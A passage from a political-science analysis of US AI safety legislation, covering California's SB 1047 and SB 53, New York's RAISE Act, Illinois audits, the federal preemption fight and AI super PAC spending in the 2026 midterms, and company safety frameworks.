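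The advocates, who had tried to win by argument, did not believe Newsom's explanation for the veto and attributed their defeat to interests. Their account in Astral Codex Ten points to wealthy investors who opposed the bill and had influence with the governor, above all Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election. This evidence is circumstantial, because Newsom would have had the same donors whatever he believed. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave KQED a milder explanation. He said few people in the state capital could judge the bill's effects, and a veto may have looked like the safer choice when so many in the industry called the bill dangerous.

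Astral Codex Ten also claims, not quite correctly, that nobody really objected to SB 1047 for ignoring small models. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that small companies can build risky models, and that they had taken the same position on SB 1047. Newsom therefore did not invent the argument, though the groups may have used it as a tactic, since a bill covering more companies would have had more opponents.

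SB 1047 was what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics, with costs for a few companies and benefits spread over everyone. The interest-group account explains the veto well, but it explains the legislature's vote less well, since large majorities supported the bill even though the biggest companies in the state's most important industry opposed it.

### Andreessen's cartel

A year earlier, the investor Marc Andreessen had predicted different sides. In *AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) applied Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists to the campaign for AI regulation. A month later he said on a podcast that "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel" (Confino 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*). On this view, the Baptists were people sincerely worried about AI, and the bootleggers were the large developers, who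 wanted rules too expensive for start-ups and open-source projects to follow.

Andreessen's claim had some basis in 2023, when OpenAI was openly calling for the government to license powerful models. If he was right, the largest developers should have welcomed SB 1047, but three of them fought it. Astral Codex Ten regards this as proof that the capture theory was wrong. Their opposition is strong evidence about this bill but weaker evidence about what large companies want in general, because a company can favour a licence that it helps to design and still oppose a duty of care that exposes it to lawsuits.

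The text of the bill is a better reason for doubt. A rule keeps out new competitors only if it applies to them, and SB 1047 exempted anyone who had not spent $100 million on training a model or $10 million on adapting a large one. Start-ups still had an indirect reason to worry. Many build on models that Meta and others let anyone download, and the bill's duty of care extended to modified copies. Developers might have stopped releasing their models if they could be held responsible for what strangers did with them. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li claimed that the shutdown requirement would destroy open-source AI, but in the final text it applied only to copies that the developer controlled.

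Andreessen also had a stake in the outcome. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, and he sat on the board of Meta. The firm ran one of the loudest campaigns against the bill.

### The second attempt

On the day of the veto, Newsom set up an expert working group to propose a better approach. Li, the Carnegie Endowment's president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes led the group. The advocates were dismayed because Li had opposed SB 1047 and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up.

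Yet the group's June 2025 report recommended published safety plans, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside assessments. According to *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI politics newsletter Transformer, the recommendations mostly matched the bill Newsom had vetoed, except that the group hardly discussed legal liability. Kwak suggested looking for cultural capture by comparing experts with different ties to an industry. Here an expert with close ties to the bill's opponents came to recommend much of what was in it, which suggests that the evidence persuaded her.

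Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, also supported this approach. After the veto, he suggested breaking the bill into smaller parts such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, recalls predicting after the veto that lawmakers would turn from frontier AI to broad consumer protection bills like Colorado's.

Wiener wrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow the report. The strongest version, in July 2025, would have required outside audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. On August 11, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

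Most of the cuts came in the final version of September 5. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, lists them as changes made "to address opposition concerns". Wiener removed the audits. The revenue above which developers faced the full requirements rose from $100 million to $500 million, the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors lost whistleblower protection.

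Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later. "This is something that Anthropic actually already does", Amodei said of its disclosure rules. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. Meta then called the law "a positive step", as KQED reported in *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Google took no public position. Despite the softer tone, parts of the industry were still resisting AI regulation. Meta had launched a political fund for that purpose in August, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman were backing another.

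### The two bills compared

The table sets the final text of SB 1047 beside the law that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Full duties for developers with such a model and over $500 million in annual revenue; a short report from smaller ones |
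| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; developers state how far they used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; theft of a model counts only if someone is hurt |
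| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent, where a violation causes harm or imminent danger; also damages | Up to $1 million per violation, including failure to publish or report |
| Trade secrets | Attorney general may read the full safety protocol | Developers may black out passages if they give a reason |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
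| Computing providers | Must check who their large customers are | No duties |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

The most important change, in the second row, is that each developer sets its own standard under SB 53, whereas under SB 1047 a court could have decided that a developer had not been careful enough. The state can now punish a developer only for lying, staying silent or breaking its own rules. The maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that must meet the full requirements. The San Francisco Public Press calculates that this comes to $20,000 a life for an accident that kills 50 people, though the fine is for breaking the disclosure rules rather than for the deaths, and victims can still sue under ordinary law. Transformer suggests that the published frameworks could help them by showing a court what the industry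 considers reasonable care.

### Price of passage or capture

There is a fair case for calling SB 53 captured by industry. The legislature's analysts attributed the cuts to the opposition. When the Public Press asked who had requested particular edits, Senator Scott Wiener's staff replied that they were "unable to answer these questions", although his spokesman said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had all taken part. The law also overrides local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, so developers avoid city ordinances like the one Harvard faced in Cambridge. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Wiener's office, promotes the bill partly by pointing out that it puts existing voluntary commitments into law and creates no new liability for harm.

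But the companies did not get everything they asked for. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, an end to the developer's duties when somebody else substantially modified a model, and no special whistleblower rules for AI. They got none of these. OpenAI's request led only to a clause that lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. A late change broadened the law by counting a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, instead of the 100 in the earlier text. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had questioned the higher number at a hearing.

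The trade groups also asked for something close to what Andreessen had described. They objected that the law covered only large developers and wanted coverage to depend on how dangerous a model was, so that the law would also bind smaller companies. The working group had given the same advice, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the request was not purely self-interested. But it would have imposed costs on the large companies' smaller rivals. The legislature did the opposite by raising the revenue threshold, so the law exempts start-ups and does not protect a cartel.

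Anthropic may have supported the bill out of self-interest, like a bootlegger, out of conviction, like a Baptist, or both. Suppose one company already spends $10 million a year on testing and disclosure and its rival spends $4 million. A law requiring everyone to match the first company would cost it nothing extra and cost the rival $6 million a year. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic praised the "level playing field" the bill would create and warned that without it competition might push companies to cut back their safety programmes. An advantage of a few million dollars is small for companies of this size, so I doubt it was the main motive, though a reputation for responsibility may be worth much more.

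The cuts were meant to win the governor's signature, since Wiener already had his majorities in 2024. SB 53 did about as well in the Senate as SB 1047 had, and votes against it in the Assembly fell from 16 to 7. The cuts won the signature and made the industry's opposition much quieter. The committee's list for SB 53 has nine opponents, though several are associations that speak for many companies. "Price of passage" therefore describes SB 53 better than "capture", though the companies had a large say in what was cut.

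### New York copies the cuts

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 was final. One of its sponsors, Alex Bores, later ran for Congress. The bill was much tougher than SB 53. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it let state officials read most of what companies had blacked out of their safety plans. It also required developers to report incidents that merely increased the risk of serious harm. In autumn 2025, the San Francisco Public Press suggested that New York might have withstood the lobbying better than California.

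Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank that runs to June 2026, describes the changes. New York adopted California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and its definition of catastrophe. It dropped whistleblower protections, which California had kept in part. The signed law also omits an early requirement for outside evaluation, which had met fierce opposition. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation is now at most $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article in The Paypers, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

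New York therefore copied California's concessions as well as its idea. This fits the interest-group account, since companies that had won those cuts in California would want them elsewhere. But a governor with no view on AI might have done the same, because SB 53 was the only law of its kind that had passed and that some developers had endorsed. Copying another state's law also saves legislators the work of settling definitions, and MultiState thought that coordination could help the state laws withstand a federal challenge.

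### Illinois adds the audits

Illinois went further than California and New York, which would not have happened if each state had conceded a little more to the industry than the last. Its law, SB 315, shares California's basic structure, including the same deadlines for reporting incidents, the same threshold of 50 casualties, and protections for whistleblowers. It also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, a provision that California and New York had deleted from their bills. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. The audits will begin two years before the date that Wiener had proposed and then dropped.

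One explanation is that Illinois has less to lose. The companies that SB 53 was expected to cover were all based around San Francisco, so most of the cost of an Illinois audit falls on employers and shareholders in another state. California had the same advantage when it set its early car standards. But these companies are not based in New York either, and it gave up the audits, so location cannot explain why New York was less strict.

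The other explanation is that legislators had learned something by 2026. CSIS reports that in April Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of weaknesses in major operating systems without human help. Even the White House, which opposed state regulation of AI, briefly considered requiring a government review of such models before release, though it settled for a voluntary scheme in June. Illinois had approved its bill by then, and New York had finished its bill months earlier. The timing in Illinois fits a policy window opened by the news about Mythos. But one state and one shock are not enough to be sure, and an able sponsor or a distracted industry might have had the same result.

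### The four tests

The timing is mixed evidence on whether ideas or interests led to SB 53. The arguments for the bill were the same as in 2024, and the companies had no less at stake in 2025. The text changed, and the companies' positions followed, as the interest-group account predicts. But the working group made that change possible by giving Newsom a version of the idea that he could present as his own. This is close to Rodrik's point that ideas add to the list of options. Jim Steyer, who founded the campaign group Common Sense Media, thought Newsom's decision would depend on his need for the industry's money, but Newsom signed anyway. The donors who supposedly explain the veto were still there a year later, so they alone cannot explain why he signed.

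SB 53 and the RAISE Act are weak evidence that ideas drive adoption, because they mostly require what the large developers already did and so impose few losses on them. The Illinois audit requirement is stronger evidence, because the industry had defeated such a duty twice and no rival industry had asked for it. Audit firms will gain, but in 2025 hardly any specialised in AI. However, the public had some organised support. California's labour federation and the service workers' union both registered support for SB 53, and philanthropists pay for much of the advocates' work. The developers also have yet to bear the loss from the audits, and they may get the deadline postponed, as carmakers repeatedly did in the 1970s.

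A simple theory of interests has the most trouble explaining the variation between states. It predicts that California, home to most of the industry, would act last, but California acted first. The researchers and campaigners who worried about AI also lived there, and Wiener met them socially. Industry interests seem to explain the content of the laws better than the order in which states adopted them. California, which had the most to lose, passed a law without audits, while Illinois, which had little to lose, passed one with them. New York does not fit this pattern.

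The details of these laws also reflect both ideas and interests. CSIS traces their common structure to a small circle of people who worked on several of them. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, campaigned for SB 1047 and then led part of the drafting of the European code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped write both the California report and another part of the code. This circle is an epistemic community, and its framework survived in every state. Most of the provisions that would have let outsiders judge or punish a developer did not survive. None of the later bills revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and CSIS concludes that the laws that passed are those that mirror industry practice.

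### The next states

Massachusetts and Michigan had bills pending when CSIS made its comparison. The Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, uses California's thresholds and would leave outside evaluation optional. The Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would require outside evaluation and also cover some models that cost only $5 million to train.

The interest-group account predicts that the Massachusetts version will spread. Developers already comply with its terms in California, so the same law in another state would cost them almost nothing, and they have little reason to fight it. The account predicts that Michigan's bill will lose its audits and its coverage of cheap models before it passes, and CSIS thinks both provisions are at risk. It also predicts that companies will spend their money on seeking a federal override if state laws begin to diverge, because a single national rule is worth more to them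 than a victory in any one legislature.

The ideas-based account predicts that state requirements will depend on what legislators learn. If another model alarms officials as Mythos did, audits should appear in new bills and be restored to old ones, including in California, where the working group recommended outside assessment and the industry is strongest.

The two forecasts will be easiest to tell apart before the Illinois audit requirement takes effect in 2028. If an audit costs a developer $5 million and adapting the report for a second state costs $200,000, then until 2028 a developer that faces an audit bill in Michigan or California has the full $5 million at stake. If the bill passes anyway, belief is the better explanation. Once the developer has to pay for the Illinois audit, each further state adds only $200,000, and developers may stop resisting even if their views haven't changed.

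## The fight over a federal override of state AI laws

A developer that faces different rules in Illinois, California and New York would rather have one federal law, as carmakers did in the 1960s. The AI industry has sought one with the president's support and a campaign network that started with about $100 million. Congress had not passed an override by early December 2026. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, November 29, 2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal attempt at an override since December 2025.

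The industry was rich and organised but failed to get what it wanted. This is weaker evidence against the interest-group account than it seems, because the industry's opponents were also organised and some of their money came from another AI company.

### From a ten-year freeze to a voluntary accord

Republicans made the first attempt in summer 2025, when they put a ten-year freeze on state AI laws into the budget bill. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that a freeze, unlike preemption, only pauses state laws and need not replace them with a federal rule. A budget bill was the industry's easiest route because it can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

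That autumn Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, tried to add an override to the annual defence bill. State lawmakers of both parties objected (Whitford, 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*). One of them, James Maroney of Connecticut, called an override without a federal standard "legislative malpractice". Scalise gave up in December. According to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, the coalition that stopped him included child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

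State governments also had a stake, because an override takes power from the legislators who wrote the laws and the attorneys general who enforce them. Both have easy access to their state's members of Congress. Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, calls preemption the Republicans' biggest internal divide on technology and mentions governors who defended their states' rules against the White House. The interest-group account can therefore explain part of the Senate's vote, because the states were an organised group that stood to lose.

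President Trump then acted without Congress. His December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by order. Six months later, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The next proposal offered much more. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) sets out the terms. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use the models. In return, developers with more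 than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and face penalties of up to $1 million a day. They would also undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The draft went further than any state law on audits and penalties, yet the safety groups rejected it. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, called the override a "generational mistake" and argued that it would turn the minimum that states now require into the most they could ever require. His group had started advertising against an override in Trahan's home state before the draft appeared. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it took away more protection than it gave. House Democrats, labour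 unions and consumer groups also opposed it, some within hours.

The safety groups also had a practical reason to refuse, since an election was five months away. Suppose a group values the June draft at 60 points, a stronger federal law with a narrower override at 100, and no federal law, with the state laws still in force, at 30. Refusing is the better choice if the group thinks it has more than a 43 percent chance of getting the stronger law later.

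In under a year, the industry's allies had gone from seeking a ten-year override with no federal rule to seeking a three-year one with regular audits. Transformer had predicted in December 2025 that they would have to concede far more next time. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the FRONTIER Act, but by late September Congress seemed unlikely to pass anything on AI before the election except perhaps a weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

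The White House turned to voluntary promises instead. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its term for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House set the accord's first deadlines on December 3. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

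Developers had fought compulsory audits in California and New York, but several of them accepted the accord's audits, which no court can enforce. The accord cannot override state law, so the industry still faces the Illinois audits that start in 2028. It may help the industry in Congress, because companies that already employ auditors can argue that a statute is unnecessary or should copy the accord.

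### The two campaign networks

Both sides spent most of their election money through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single national law. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's purpose as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

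The model was Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the group raises a huge fund, spends heavily against a few candidates who want regulation, and supports friendly candidates in both parties. Most members of Congress never face its advertisements, but they can see what happened to those who did.

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide by a progressive organiser, reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* had reported the first $20 million early in 2026. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network. Even with that restriction,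 the gift can help campaigns, because paying for staff and lobbying frees other donors' money for elections.

A third set of groups, which Gage calls AI populists, cares more about who controls AI than about catastrophic risk. Its money comes from teachers' unions, Democratic donors and people who work in technology.

Estimates of the total depend on who counted and what they included. Gage uses the newsletter Transformer's tracker. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports the count from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that the writer Molly White runs. Sledge worked from federal election filings for The Intercept. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios on election day, also gives a figure.

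| Whose count | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's tracker, in Gage | AI-focused super PACs up to November 6 | $72.3 million: $27.9 million on the industry side, $44.4 million on the safety and populist side |
| Tech Influence Watch, in Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Sledge | The two main networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| Curi | The two main networks, nearly 50 races | More than $50 million |

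On Transformer's count, the side that wanted more regulation outspent the industry side by about 60 percent.

### A defeat in New York, then a Democratic wave

The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, more than 40% of their spending in all the primaries.

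Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future wanted Bores's defeat to warn other legislators, but the industry kept one author of a state AI law out of Congress without replacing him with an opponent of such laws. A member of Congress could not easily conclude from the result that supporting AI regulation loses votes.

After New York the industry became more cautious. Sledge calculates that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending up to late October went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Spending on safe seats can still benefit the industry, since a candidate who is certain to win will be voting on AI bills in January and may remember who helped.

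The network did badly in competitive races. It backed the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, where estimates of its spending range from $3.2 million (Transformer's tracker) to $4.8 million (Stan). Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Gage lists two more defeats, of House candidates in Montana and North Carolina. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) concludes that crypto and AI groups won the races they were always going to win, but that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

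Party explains these results better than money does. The table shows the candidates Gage names and leaves out the safe seats that Leading the Future won.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, regardless of which network funded them. The two sides backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district, where Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by the industry, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by the safety side. The populist groups can claim that all eleven of their targets lost, but ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and both groups counted Ohio senator Jon Husted among their targets.

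The winning candidates Public First backed include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored a broad AI law in Colorado. Both will bring experience of these fights to the House, where the next override bill may start.

### What voters thought

Gage notes that 56 percent of voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In another NBC poll just before the election, only 3 percent called data centres the most important issue facing the country (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

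These figures are compatible, because the exit poll measured whether the issue mattered at all and the other two measured which issue mattered most. A voter can worry about a nearby data centre and still choose a candidate because of prices or Trump. The CBS News exit polls in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) fit this reading, because most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and voted Republican anyway. Reason also cites advertising data in which Democrats who campaigned on data centres tended to do worse than those who did not, though by then many Republicans had also turned against data centres.

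People voted directly on data centres in 41 local ballot contests, and the side that wanted restrictions won 40. Mills counts 27 approved measures that limited or opposed construction and 13 rejected measures that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a new review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

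The votes show that people will act against the AI industry when it affects them directly, but they are much weaker evidence of what people think about safety rules for frontier models. A new data centre can raise electricity bills and use local water, so its neighbours have a clear stake and could vote on it, whereas no referendum was held on audits. Buchanan's respondents did include AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies. But a legislator can infer from this only that voters would welcome some kind of rule, which leaves its content to the people negotiating it.

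### Why the result settles little

The industry's defeat is weak evidence against the interest-group account. Olson's theory predicts that a small, organised group will beat a large, unorganised one, but in 2026 the industry faced organised opponents who, by Transformer's count, spent more on the election than it did. The result is also weak evidence for the ideational account. The Democratic wave had many causes, and Curi found that the two networks' advertisements mostly avoided AI, so they can hardly have changed what voters believed about it. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had records that favoured rapid AI adoption, but that means little without the same figure for the Republicans who won.

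The Senate's July 2025 vote to strike out the freeze on state AI laws is better evidence than anything in the election. Republicans controlled Congress, and neither super PAC network existed yet, so senators had no safety super PAC to fear. Child-safety campaigners, who had no financial stake, helped to defeat a proposal that some of the richest companies in the country wanted. The vote shows that the industry was already losing before anyone outspent it, though not that ideas alone beat interests, because the states also had a stake.

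### Is Anthropic's money an idea or an interest?

Public First would have much less influence without Anthropic's money. Olson argued that a group can get a common benefit if one member gains enough from it to pay the full cost alone. The question is what Anthropic could gain that is worth $40 million.

Having a lighter compliance burden than its rivals is too small an advantage for Anthropic to recoup the gift. If the gift raised the chance of a federal safety law by 5 percentage points, the law would have to be worth $800 million to Anthropic for the gift to break even. In the earlier example, a law cost a less careful rival $6 million a year, and at that rate Anthropic's advantage would take more than 130 years to reach $800 million. A reputation for responsibility could be worth far more, particularly in attracting large customers and new staff.

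Fear of an accident could also justify the gift financially. Suppose Anthropic's managers believe that a disaster at any developer would cost their company $50 billion, through public anger and emergency laws, and that a good federal law would lower the chance of one by 2 percentage points. The law is then worth $1 billion to them, and raising its chance of passing by 5 points is worth $50 million. A manager who thought the risk was a tenth as large would not make the gift. This financial interest depends on a belief about how dangerous the technology is, and Rodrik adds ideas to the economist's equation through such beliefs.

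OpenAI is the best comparison. It sells similar products, faces the same state laws and could be hurt by the same accident, yet its president helped fund the other side. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, trace the split to competing visions of the future. Some OpenAI employees disagreed with their president. Gage lists staff from both OpenAI and Anthropic among the donors to Dream NYC, a group allied with Public First. OpenAI's employees have little financial reason to help a network that their president's donations oppose.

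Carson's position supports the same conclusion. He also speaks for Public First, and a network that only wanted to impose Anthropic's costs on Anthropic's rivals should have liked the June draft, which would have required audits of every large developer. He fought it to preserve the states' powers. However, Anthropic itself may be more willing to accept an override than the groups it supports.

On balance, Anthropic's beliefs seem to explain its donation, and its commercial position made donating easier. A harder test would be whether it supports a rule that would burden it more than its competitors. Requiring approval before the release of the most powerful models would burden the leading developer most, so a company that supported the requirement while in the lead would be acting on conviction.

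Public First offers campaign money to candidates who support safeguards, and Leading the Future offers it to candidates who want an override. The donor's motive makes no difference to the legislator who receives the money, so even donations motivated by ideas influence politicians in the way the interest-group account describes.

### The Congress of 2027

Democrats take control of both houses in January. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) projected in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they would hold up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With those numbers and every Democrat in favor, a bill would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

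The timing also suits an override. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that when Congress has overridden state technology laws, it has rarely taken over a whole policy area and has usually acted with votes from both parties, after conflicting laws had begun to multiply but before they were deeply entrenched. AI is at that stage, with three state laws in place and the first compulsory audits due in 2028.

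The interest-group account predicts that developers would accept published frameworks and outside auditors, which several of them have already promised the White House, in exchange for an override that lasts longer than three years. They still want one national rule, and the Illinois audits give them a new reason to hurry. State officials would bargain to keep some of their powers. Any requirement for approval before release would be dropped unless a large developer wanted it. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is committed for several elections, so members in marginal seats cannot assume its threat has gone.

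The ideational account predicts that the federal law's content will follow what the new majority believes, whatever the developers are willing to trade. Hashim expects a law in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models and has a narrower override than the FRONTIER Act's. Federal rules could then set a minimum that states may exceed, as the Clean Air Act does for power plants and as the Center for American Progress wants for AI. But voters who worry about electricity bills and jobs may persuade Congress to deal with those first. In that case, safety rules would depend on members such as Wiener and Rutinel, who have drafts ready and a reason to push them.

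A federal law that required approval before release and left the Illinois audits in place would be a clear loss for the developers, and their interests would hardly explain it. A law that wrote the accord into statute and cancelled the state laws would give them what they have sought since 2025, though with more concessions in return. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects a less clear-cut outcome, in which a federal standard is possible and the patchwork of state laws remains.

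## Company safety frameworks and the European code of practice

The state laws and the federal drafts all require developers to publish a safety framework. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, two years before California required them. A dozen developers now have one, and officials in California and Europe have based rules on the same format. Anthropic and several rivals have since weakened the most expensive promise in their frameworks, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous to handle.

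### What a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed company safety frameworks in 2023. These consist mainly of if-then promises. The developer names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model comes close to having it. Some safeguards make a model harder to misuse, and others protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer promises to wait.

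METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reaches CBRN-4 if it can substantially help a moderately well-funded state programme, for example by designing new weapons. To see how close one model was to these thresholds, Anthropic ran trials of how much it helped novices and tested it on laboratory questions and the steps for acquiring a pathogen.

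OpenAI's framework has a similar pair of thresholds. At "High", a model can help novices create known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. At "Critical", a model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

All twelve frameworks that METR compared include safeguards on release, and eleven include protection for model weights. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. METR checked only whether each element was present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks for quality and found the commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or check whether it had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54 percent, three times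 the median score.

### From one company to twelve

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices.

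The Seoul commitments were easy for companies to make. CSIS ranks them among the lightest of the nine sets of rules it compared, and thinks governments probably negotiated them with the companies in the weeks before the summit. Like the biologists at Asilomar, the companies kept control of the details. Interests can readily explain why a norm spreads when it places little burden on companies and they write it themselves, but they less easily explain why Anthropic went first, when no government had asked it to.

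### Promises revised

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 or later. Other developers have also tightened or loosened theirs.

| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Weaker: stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability, and reserved the right to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones |
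| By December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Stronger: covered harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Weaker: retreated from its promise to pause on its own |
| By June 2026 | Meta | Mixed: added provisions on losing control of a model, but weakened its promise to stop |

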